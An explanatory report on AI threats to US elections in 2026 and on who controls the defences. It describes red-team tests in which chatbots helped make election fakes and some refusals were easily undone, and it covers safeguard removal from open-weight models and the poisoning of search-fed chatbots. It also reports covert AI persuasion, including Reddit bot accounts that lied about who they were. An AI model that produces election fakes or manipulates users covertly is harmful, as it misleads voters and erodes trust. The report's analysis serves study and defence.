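Jackson and colleagues agreed with CISA that AI mostly made existing problems worse, and added that many of the threats were about communication. They found this encouraging because offices could update the plans they already had. But they also wanted technology companies to contact election offices first, since officials lack the time, and noted that refusals to certify results would end up in court. An exercise of this kind can show where a response stalls, but not how often such an attack happens or how many voters it would affect.

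Officials have had access to more training since then. The EAC opened the Learning Lab, a free online platform, in September 2024. By comparison, one national certification programme charged $5,508 in registration fees in 2025. More than 1,300 officials had joined the Learning Lab by June 2026, but even if each came from a different jurisdiction, they would represent only about one jurisdiction in eight. The officials who used the EAC's online training through the 2025 fiscal year served more than 80 million voters, which suggests that large offices were heavily represented. More than 3,400 officials attended the EAC's workshops in the same fiscal year.

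Some newer material deals with AI specifically. The nonprofit CivAI published *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026) with Arizona State University and The Elections Group, a consultancy. The university also launched an AI + Elections Lab to help offices explore AI tools. All of this costs an office little money but takes staff time.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

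Officials' statements about what they need do not show what would happen if they got it. None of these surveys compares how well-staffed and badly staffed offices coped with an attack. The claim that tired staff make more mistakes is plausible, but McLaughlin and Handy base it on research from other fields. Officials are also very confident in their own work. In the Elections & Voting Information Center's survey, 98.5% said just before the 2024 election that they were ready to run it. In CLOSUP's *Michigan local governments highly confident in election integrity, wary of disinformation* (2026), a University of Michigan survey of township and city leaders, 92% were very confident that their jurisdiction would run an accurate election in November 2026, up from 87% in 2020. Yet the share who said election costs were a problem for the budget also rose over that period, from 41% to 49%.

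Both results can be true, because a clerk can count ballots accurately and still have no time to answer a rumour. But the results make it hard to argue that budget pressure has so far made the count less reliable.

Another weakness of the Brennan Center's figures is that fewer than one in ten of the officials it invited in 2026 replied. The three-point margin of error accounts for chance, and weighting corrects for region and size, but neither helps if officials with money troubles were more likely to reply. Ignoring the weights, if 47% of those who did not reply thought their budgets had to grow, the share among all invited officials would be 50% instead of 80%. The survey could also understate the need, because clerks with no spare time may be the least likely to reply. The Elections & Voting Information Center's survey had a higher response rate, 21%, but could be biased in the same ways.

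Respondents also stand to gain from larger budgets, as do some of the organisations that publish the findings. The EAC's workforce report ends by asking Congress for money to expand the EAC's own training, and the EAC funded McLaughlin and Handy's study. Several reports that agree with one another are also less independent than they look. The Maryland team's advisers included Paul Gronke, who directs the Elections & Voting Information Center, and David Levine, who co-wrote the Alliance for Securing Democracy's handbook. The 60-hour weeks in the EAC and Maryland reports both come from the center's survey.

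But self-interest does not fully explain the officials' answers, because officials who only wanted more funding would probably not have told the same researchers that they had enough money to run the election. The split between 86% and 25% looks more like an honest account of where the shortage lies.

The most awkward objection comes from officials' own spending priorities. In 2026 they told the Brennan Center that extra money would go first to wages, poll workers and voting equipment. Gronke and colleagues offered four options for spending a lasting increase in funds, and officials most often chose buildings, with training and staffing close behind. New equipment or technology came last overall, though it did better in middle-sized offices. If AI were the pressing danger, a critic might expect security software, or at least a communications officer, to rank near the top.

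Supporters reply that responding to a crisis requires general capacity. Nearly every good answer in the tabletop exercises depended on someone with the time and some experience to record a voicemail message, brief a local reporter or sort real complaints from false ones. The group chat that would expose a fake call from the secretary of state works because its members know one another, so high turnover weakens it. Better wages may therefore help more against impersonation than their place in a budget suggests.

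Some counties have used general spending to build this kind of reserve. Ada County, Idaho, trained employees from another division of the clerk's office to help with elections and gave its records team a raise of $1 an hour. It now has eight skilled people it can call on. Cobb County, Georgia, had not enlarged its election office in more than 20 years when its director, Tate Fall, won approval for new posts, including a communications specialist. Fall told McLaughlin and Handy that the 2024 election would not have gone as well without them. This is one director's judgement, with no similar county for comparison.

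The reply works better for some purchases than for others. Higher pay can keep a deputy in the job, so that someone experienced is there when a false notice appears. A poll worker hired for a day has no authority to issue a correction, and a new scanner does not add anyone to answer the telephone. Officials also sometimes want other things more than additional staff. When Gronke and colleagues asked officials about burdensome records requests, 83% said they would like the power to charge for excessive searching and redaction, and 61% wanted more staff training. In many places, a legislature would have to grant that power.

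Supporters of the capacity argument often recommend that local offices get technical help from outside. Gorman and Levine's first recommendation is that states create or expand teams of "cyber navigators", specialists who each support the local offices in one part of a state, and add AI expertise to them. Illinois started the first such programme after Russian hackers broke into its voter registration database in 2016. Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center, writing in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, responded similarly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws even experts miss. Tisler called the danger a difference of degree, credited a decade of federal and state support for much of the progress since 2016, and asked both levels of government for steady funding. A county that cannot afford its own security specialist may gain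 more from sharing one employed by the state than from a slightly larger budget.

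## The case that AI companies, platforms and lawmakers hold the decisive controls

A team of cyber navigators can help a county keep intruders out of its systems, but it cannot stop a stranger from making a fake video of that county's ballots. An election office usually learns of a fake after people have begun sharing it. The office has no say in whether an image generator draws the scene, whether a platform keeps showing it or whether a prosecutor charges the person who posted it. The people who make those decisions can protect every jurisdiction at once. If a company stops its image generator from drawing a worker stuffing a drop box, Los Angeles County and Panton both benefit without spending anything. On this argument, the limit on defending elections is what AI companies, platforms and lawmakers do.

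Company rules may already have made a difference in 2024, when generative AI did not cause the widespread damage that some people feared. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology report based on in-depth interviews with campaign professionals, concluded that company policies had helped prevent harmful uses of AI that year, but that those norms were breaking down just as image and voice cloning improved. Campaign professionals can describe the rules they ran into, but they probably know less about what held back foreign governments or anonymous hoaxers.

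### Refusals

A company can train or instruct its model to refuse certain requests. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center tested how well this works for elections. They began with text, using the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers to put false claims to six chatbots. Bode and Groome list these as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. None endorsed a conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him because chatbots tend to drift towards agreeing with the person asking.

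The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. In one example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude firmly rejected the idea that bribing one worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

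The results for images were much worse. All the chatbots helped the researchers work out how to make fake evidence convincing. Most then refused to write 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image or video tool, but Grok wrote them, with a note that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. The fakes included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo claiming there were millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering new voters.

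Some refusals were partial and easy to undo. Runway, an image and video generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When the researchers uploaded that picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. The slower version of ChatGPT would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark identifying it as fictional, and the faster version removed the mark on request.

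Other testers have measured how often such requests succeed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false stories that had spread in late 2025, including one about people rifling through a ballot drop box in Pima County, Arizona. The tool made an image for all 30 on the first attempt. In February 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got past the protections of four image tools 41% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren't great*. The two tests used different tools and prompts, so they do not establish a trend.

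When the Brennan Center reran its image prompts in October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one of six companies, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. The other three changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

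Improving one company's safeguards has a limited effect because a person who wants a fake needs only one tool that complies. Suppose, for illustration, that six tools each refuse a request nine times in ten, independently. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.47. If five of the tools always refused, the chance would fall to 0.10. But if even one tool always complies, the chance is 1, whatever the other five do.

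This calculation favours legislation over voluntary company policy, since a law can bind every company in its jurisdiction. It also overstates the problem somewhat, because many hoaxers are casual and some will give up when the tool on their phone refuses. Better refusals also cost little. Ahmed argues that modest changes would achieve much of what is needed, and OpenAI's changes took effect for everyone who uses its product, which is more protection than any county could buy for the same money.

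Companies can also loosen their rules at any time. Gemini had been one of the most restrictive chatbots in tests of political fakes by the Tow Center at Columbia University. After Google released a new image generator in October 2025, Gemini began to allow realistic images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The singer Taylor Swift was the only public figure in the tests whom Meta AI declined to depict.

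### Marking and detection

If a company will not refuse to make an image, it can at least mark it. A visible watermark is a logo or label on the picture. An invisible one, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that software can find but people cannot see. Metadata, stored in the file with the picture, can record which tool made it. With these marks, an election office could learn within minutes that a video of its staff is synthetic, before anyone has gone through the security footage.

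California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires companies to attach such provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. The act does not require a common format, and Norden pointed out that ChatGPT may therefore be unable to read Gemini's mark.

People who see a suspicious picture often ask a chatbot about it, so the Brennan Center's researchers fed their fakes back to the chatbots. Most failed to identify the fakes, even when they had generated the images themselves. Some attributed a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. The researchers repeated the test after the California law took effect, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots were not checking for the labels the law requires. Norden named Gemini as the exception.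 It read the metadata, which improved its results, and its answers described the metadata as only one piece of evidence.

This looks like a problem that companies could fix and election offices can't. But NewsGuard found that users could easily crop out Google's visible watermark, and fakes made with software that adds no mark have none to detect. A mark can show that an image is synthetic, but a missing mark doesn't show that the image is real.

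### What chatbots tell voters

Companies have the most direct control over the answers their own chatbots give. About half of American adults have used a chatbot, but in a Pew Research Center survey that Bode and Groome cite, only 8% said they had asked one for information about the 2026 election. That is still around 20 million people. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots also recommended candidates.

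Several groups checked AI answers in 2025 and 2026, and their results appear to conflict. Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited chatbots and Google's AI overviews on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. He found about 92% to 95% of answers accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) study that put 2,400 prompts to six models in ten states, reported much lower accuracy. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covered ChatGPT and Google's AI search, while Forum AI's study, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), covered four chatbots and many news topics.

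| Audit | Main result | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Greene, in Bode and Groome | 92% to 95% accurate | An inaccurate answer |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 71% accurate and complete in English, 55% in Spanish | Also a correct answer that left out something a voter needed |
| States United Democracy Center | Factual errors fell from 7–8% in 2025 to zero in 2026 | A verifiable factual error; incomplete answers counted separately |
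| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Nearly 36% of election answers had an error | At least one factual error anywhere in the answer |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a failed answer. In the ISD study, 12% of English answers were wrong or out of date, which is not very far from the 5% to 8% that Greene's figures imply. Most of the other failures were correct answers that left something out, such as a deadline. ISD also ran each prompt only once and chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its figures probably overstate the national error rate. Some errors were still serious. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

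If each of the 8% of adults who asked a chatbot had asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, roughly 0.4% to 0.6% of all adults, or at least a million people, would have received a wrong answer. Many of those adults actually asked about other things, and some would check the answer elsewhere. A company can correct a wrong answer for all its users at once, while an election office may never learn that anyone received it.

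States United found a zero error rate, which is evidence that companies can fix factual errors. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, it gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. States United Democracy Center also found that the AI tools sent people to their state's official election website less than half the time. During the study, Google switched from written summaries to lists of links for many election questions, and the officials whose voters relied on the summaries had no say in the change.

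### Algorithmic poisoning

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without any access to the model. A chatbot with web search finds pages that match the question and summarises them. On a subject with few reliable pages, which ISD calls a data void, someone can supply much of what the chatbot reads by publishing a handful of false ones. Isabel Linzer of CDT told CyberScoop that influence operations and political campaigns now structure their material to rank highly in AI answers. CDT's report on the midterms calls the danger "algorithmic poisoning".

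In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The chatbots' answers may have made the claim look more credible than a social media post could.

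Senate races attract journalists, who can publish accurate reports when reliable information is missing. They might not cover a moved polling place in a small county, so the election office's own notice could be the only reliable page about it.

CDT's research also found the gap between AI companies and election officials that Linzer described just before the midterms. The two sides have no established understanding of what to expect from each other, and officials cannot control what AI tools produce about their elections. Norden said that some companies train election officials, but not nearly enough. Part of the problem is that thousands of local offices cannot each maintain a relationship with half a dozen companies, so even a well-staffed county may have nobody to call about a wrong answer. Closing the gap would require a common channel, which the companies or the states would have to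 set up.

### Takedowns and removal

AI companies can see how customers use the models they host and can close the accounts of those who misuse them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said the copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. No local election office could have found the people behind these stories. But OpenAI acted too late to stop some of the stories from being published, and it can see only what happens on its own service.

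A company can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic initially offered its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos, only to technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could fix their own systems first. Experts quoted by The Fulcrum expected tools with similar abilities to become widely available soon. Such a restriction gives defenders time, but that helps only if someone installs the repairs. Georgia's counties, for example, are still waiting for a patch that their vendor released in 2023.

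Once a fake is circulating, the platform decides whether to remove it, label it or show it to fewer people. Platforms in the United States mostly make this decision alone, but election authorities in Brazil and South Korea can order removals. EconoTimes reported ISD's finding that platforms had shifted some election oversight from professional fact-checkers to automated systems and users' contributions, and disclosed little about how the AI features worked. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme. By October 26, 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, with 57% of the appearances on X. Not all of these involved AI, and the count does not measure how many voters saw them.

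Voluntary promises have not lasted well. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, technology companies signed an accord on AI and elections. Norden said the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and he knew of no recent reporting on whether companies had kept to it. In March 2026, Senator Warner (2026) asked AI companies for new commitments, including a way for victims of impersonation to report it and a system for platforms to share what they detect. Because the federal government was doing less, the Brennan Center wanted companies to publish regular reports on foreign operations, as OpenAI and Meta had done before.

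Companies hold strong controls but have been using several of them less, which complicates the case for them as the decisive defenders. If they are unwilling to use these controls, the constraint may lie with the lawmakers who could compel them.

### Deepfake laws and the courts

Ahead of the 2026 midterms, 26 states had laws on AI-made election content, up from five in 2023, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Most require a label on deceptive AI-made material rather than ban it. No federal law covers AI in elections. In December 2025 the President issued an executive order pressing states to abandon their AI regulations, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's order on AI is just a messaging exercise* (2025) said it had no legal weight.

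California went further than most states in September 2024. One new law, AB 2839, let people sue over the malicious spread of deceptive AI-made content around an election. It covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines as well as candidates, so it would have protected local offices directly. Another, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued, as did X and the satirical website the Babylon Bee.

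A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck down both it and AB 2655 in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects even much false political speech, and considered replying with accurate information less restrictive than a ban. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Both the First Amendment and Section 230 are obstacles for a state that wants to force platforms to remove fakes, and a state can't change either by itself.

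Disclosure laws may do better in court, and R Street reports that most states have seen no challenge to theirs. Most of these laws are new, so it is unknown whether they deter anyone. They are likely to work best on campaigns and political committees, which are easy to identify and have lawyers. An anonymous account abroad will not label its fake and has little reason to fear a state attorney general. In 2024 the Brennan Center also noted that state bills dealt almost exclusively with deepfakes in political communications, and not with false voting information from chatbots.

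R Street opposes this kind of regulation. It wants governments to encourage others to rebut false content with the truth, and argues that voters in 2024 showed they could stay sceptical. Under this approach, as under the judge's, local offices would still have to do much of the work. Strong protection for speech makes local capacity more valuable, because if the lawful remedy for a fake video of a county's ballots is a true account of what happened to them, the county has to provide it.

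### The limits of control at the source

Open-weight models are the largest gap in company control. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer cannot see what users do with it or cut off their access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models, and that some developers release them without any. Users can also word their requests to get around the safeguards on models that companies host themselves.

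Bernardi and colleagues also expect controls on AI developers to weaken. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. As costs fall, regulators would have to watch ever smaller developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. Blunt restrictions also block good uses. For example, a filter that refuses every picture of a ballot drop box would stop a county from generating one for its voter guide.

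Their alternative is adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. They divide it into three kinds of measure, which apply to the false notice about a polling place as follows:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful act harder or riskier. A state can make it a crime to deceive voters about where to vote, and a platform can verify that accounts belong to real people.
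- **Defence** stops the act from causing harm. Voters learn in advance where to find the right address, and detection tools flag the fake.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. Officials investigate openly and, in an extreme case, run the election again, as authorities have done in Germany and Malawi.

The paper by Bernardi and colleagues is the main reply to the case for company control, but it supports the case for local offices less than it may appear to. It counts criminal law and platform rules as adaptation too, so it argues only against relying on controls on the model alone. Its election measures are illustrations, and it makes no claim about which works best. It does say that adaptation depends on institutions' technical and financial capacity, which a clerk with nobody to answer the telephone largely lacks.

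Work from 2026 answers some of the questions the 2024 paper left open. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) called for combining rules for models, platforms and content marking with public education, and for a limited role for criminal law. The chatbot audits show more precisely how the two approaches depend on each other. De la Fuente and colleagues found that election officials and civil society groups produced most of the sources the models cited. Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to federal pages that, according to Norden, the current administration had taken down. Norden also suggested that chatbots did well on old conspiracy theories because they could draw on a large record of debunking. A claim that appears the day before an election has no such record until someone writes one, and the county usually has to do that for local claims.

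Voters often reach official voting information through a company's product, so whether they get correct information depends on both the company and the election office. Suppose a chatbot sends voters to the official page 40% of the time and that page is up to date 90% of the time. Voters then reach correct official information through the chatbot 36% of the time. A page that was always up to date would raise that to 40%, while a chatbot that linked to it twice as often would raise it to 72%. In a county whose page is up to date only 30% of the time, voters would reach correct official information 12% of the time. Doubling the links would raise that to 24%, and keeping the page up to date 90% of the time would raise it to 36%.

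## The case that public trust and political leaders matter more

Voters who reach the correct official page still have to believe it, and on this view their belief is the main constraint on defending elections. People judge claims about elections largely by whom they already trust, and politicians influence that trust far more than a county clerk can. Supporters argue that false election claims spread because people want them and leaders repeat them, so AI-made fakes add little. They also argue that AI does change minds, but mainly in conversations that no election office takes part in.

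### The demand for false claims

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, examined the fears that generative AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that demand limits how much false content people consume. False stories were already free and abundant, yet the average internet user saw very few, and a small group of very active users with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions consumed most. The paper also noted that Photoshop had made convincing fakes possible for decades. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to make up the difference. Tailored messages would still have to reach people, and generative AI does not make that cheaper.

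They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University tested similar predictions against the 2024 elections. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some were parodies, and others were campaign materials that a candidate had openly improved with AI. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, which found misleading material made without AI seven times as often as AI-made content in the US campaign.

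Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that successful false claims mostly reach people who already agree with them and do not need a polished fake to be convinced. They thought this applied best to polarised countries with close races, where both parties already reach most voters.

The cost estimate is a weaker argument for local threats than for national ones. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for one fake of a presidential candidate, but a different false notice for each of 3,000 counties, at $300 apiece, would cost $900,000 without AI and very little with it. The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and a false text message to one town may never be reported. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might have gaps.

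Other researchers accept that deepfakes did less harm than people expected but dispute the reason. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers, political consultants and other creators usually make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. This explanation is less reassuring than a lack of demand, since an anonymous account abroad has no reputation to lose. Still, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation, even around elections. Daniel Schiff, a member of that team, told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that deepfakes had nonetheless stirred up partisan hostility quite effectively in 2024. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier said AI had not driven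 two of the biggest false stories of that autumn, about migrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms had mattered much more than AI in recent national elections. They drew on a long record of failed mass persuasion. In one experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Leaders' words have more effect, but that effect depends on the listener. In one study they cite, repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats. People also stop following a party leader who goes too far against their own interests. Supporters sacrifice little by accepting a claim of election fraud, so that limit probably seldom applies to such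 claims.

By September 2026 Felix Simon, who had worked on both papers, accepted that AI persuasion was real. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argued that the difficult part was getting people's attention. He cited an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than the steep fall in the cost of producing text.

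### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that provide the best evidence of AI's persuasive power. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

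| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to the debaters' typing speed and message length. This limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

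In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026) objected in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound might not carry over to larger donations.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Debaters and canvassers, who usually persuade by speaking, may have been at a disadvantage in a typed chat with a stranger.

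These participants had agreed to an argument, which few people do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that agreement. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

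Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely detectable, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When support for a payment of $1,500 a month was counted as a vote in a hypothetical referendum, the covert chatbot shifted 1% of votes, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. The message had little effect even when it appeared, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

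Velez and colleagues expected even smaller effects on a polarised issue. But their instructions to the chatbot were deliberately restrained, and a company could go beyond instructions and train a model to persuade. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded in the same proportion as the AI's effect on Hackenburg's participants, it would fall from 21 points to about three within a year.

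Even if each open conversation had the full 21-point effect, a campaign would need nearly 5% of voters to have one shortly before voting, all pushed the same way, to gain one point in a race. Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues cite, show that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked how to vote in about 0.01%.

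Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that covert persuasion can work. Linch describes researchers from Zurich who secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users invite others to argue with them. The accounts changed minds more often than 98% of real users, partly by lying about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. But the forum's users were willing to give these arguments their attention, which people usually are not. Linch's best guess was that AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense lay somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the strong results from experiments had not carried over to the world.

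Local election offices have to stay neutral, so they can do nothing about AI persuasion. If it grows, its effect will depend on the companies that run chatbots and the people who choose to talk to them.

### A scanner fault in Westchester County

A story about election fraud can start without a deepfake, as events in Westchester County, just north of New York City, showed on November 3, 2026. Polls for the midterm elections opened at 6 a.m., and soon afterwards scanners across the county began rejecting completed paper ballots. Poll workers put the ballots in orange emergency bags to be counted later. The county makes up much of a closely contested House district, where Republican Mike Lawler was defending his seat against Democrat Cait Conley.

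Rivas (2026) collected the accusations in *'How the left steals elections'*, written for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic lawyer. Each X post's identification number includes the time of posting, so the links in the article give the order of events. The table adds the first local news report.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:14 a.m. | Claudia Tenney, a Republican member of Congress from New York, posts that Democrats "will do anything and everything to cheat" |
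| 7:44 a.m. | Conley posts a reassurance to voters |
| 8:06 a.m. | Katie Miller, a conservative commentator, calls it "how the Left steals elections" and alleges that poll workers are turning voters away |
| 8:10 a.m. | Scott Presler, an activist, says officials are trying to steal the election |
| 8:14 a.m. | A local business journal reports that ballots are going into secure bags |
| 11:23 a.m. | The county government posts about the failures |

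Katz (2026) published the 8:14 report, *Problems reported with voting machines in Westchester*. The county's 11:23 post may not have been its first. Its bipartisan Board of Elections also issued a statement confirming the fault and urging voters to stay in line. By early afternoon Lawler had told voters every ballot would count. He later said at a news conference that there were "no shenanigans", according to the Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026).

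Lawler's statement should have carried unusual weight, because he was the Republican with the most to lose from a stolen election. The county's politics might also have made the story less believable, since stopping votes in a heavily Democratic county is unlikely to help Democrats. But the AP quoted one post claiming that Democrats had voted early and that the fault would stop the Republicans who vote on election day.

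The accusations that Rivas and the AP quoted were ordinary written posts. The first appeared 74 minutes after the polls opened, which left officials very little time to preempt it. Conley's reassurance came before Miller's and Presler's accusations but did not prevent them.

The news media carried the correction far beyond Westchester. A newspaper in Iron Mountain, Michigan, published the AP's fact check, which found no credible evidence of anything but a technical problem. But its publication there is little evidence that Presler's followers read it or believed it.

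The count also left room for suspicion. A judge let officials move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse, and counting began in the village of Ardsley at 11 a.m. the next day, according to *Westchester ballot counting takes place in Arsdley* (Katz, 2026). Because the late ballots came from a Democratic area, Lawler could appear to lead early and then lose ground. Trump and his allies had treated that pattern as evidence of fraud in past elections.

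The Westchester case also supports the argument for local capacity in one respect. The AP blamed a programming error, while O'Bier (2026), in *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, blamed the barcode on the ballots, and both could describe the same mistake. The county executive, Ken Jenkins, called the failure unacceptable and promised a bipartisan review. If testing the scanners with the final printed ballots would have caught the mistake, more careful preparation could have prevented both the delay and the rumour, which no message afterwards could have done.

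### What raises confidence in an election

Leaders' unsubstantiated claims of fraud measurably damage trust in elections. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, by Nicolas Berlinski, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, describes a national survey experiment run after the 2018 midterms, when prominent Republicans were alleging fraud without evidence. People who read such claims became less confident in elections, though no less supportive of democracy. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and Trump supporters, and corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably reverse it.

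That result is discouraging for election offices, but it doesn't cover every kind of correction. Later experiments changed who gave the correction and when. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, John Carey, Nyhan and colleagues tested two approaches in the United States and Brazil. Prebunking gives people accurate information about election security before they encounter the false claim. The other approach uses speakers whose own side would gain from the fraud story, as Lawler's did in Westchester. Both raised confidence.

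Counties can prepare a prebunking message months before an election, and delayed results are an obvious subject for one. The title of a paper by Mackenzie Lockhart, Thad Kousser and colleagues states its result: *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*. Westchester's officials could not have predicted a scanner fault, but they could have told voters before the election that slow counts are normal and explained how staff guard uncounted ballots.

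Audits can help too, depending on how officials run them. In *Trust in the Count*, Jacob Jaffe, Charles Stewart and colleagues described different audits to about 2,000 Americans. People's confidence depended more on how officials conducted an audit than on what it found. An office that does a perfect audit behind closed doors may therefore gain little public trust.

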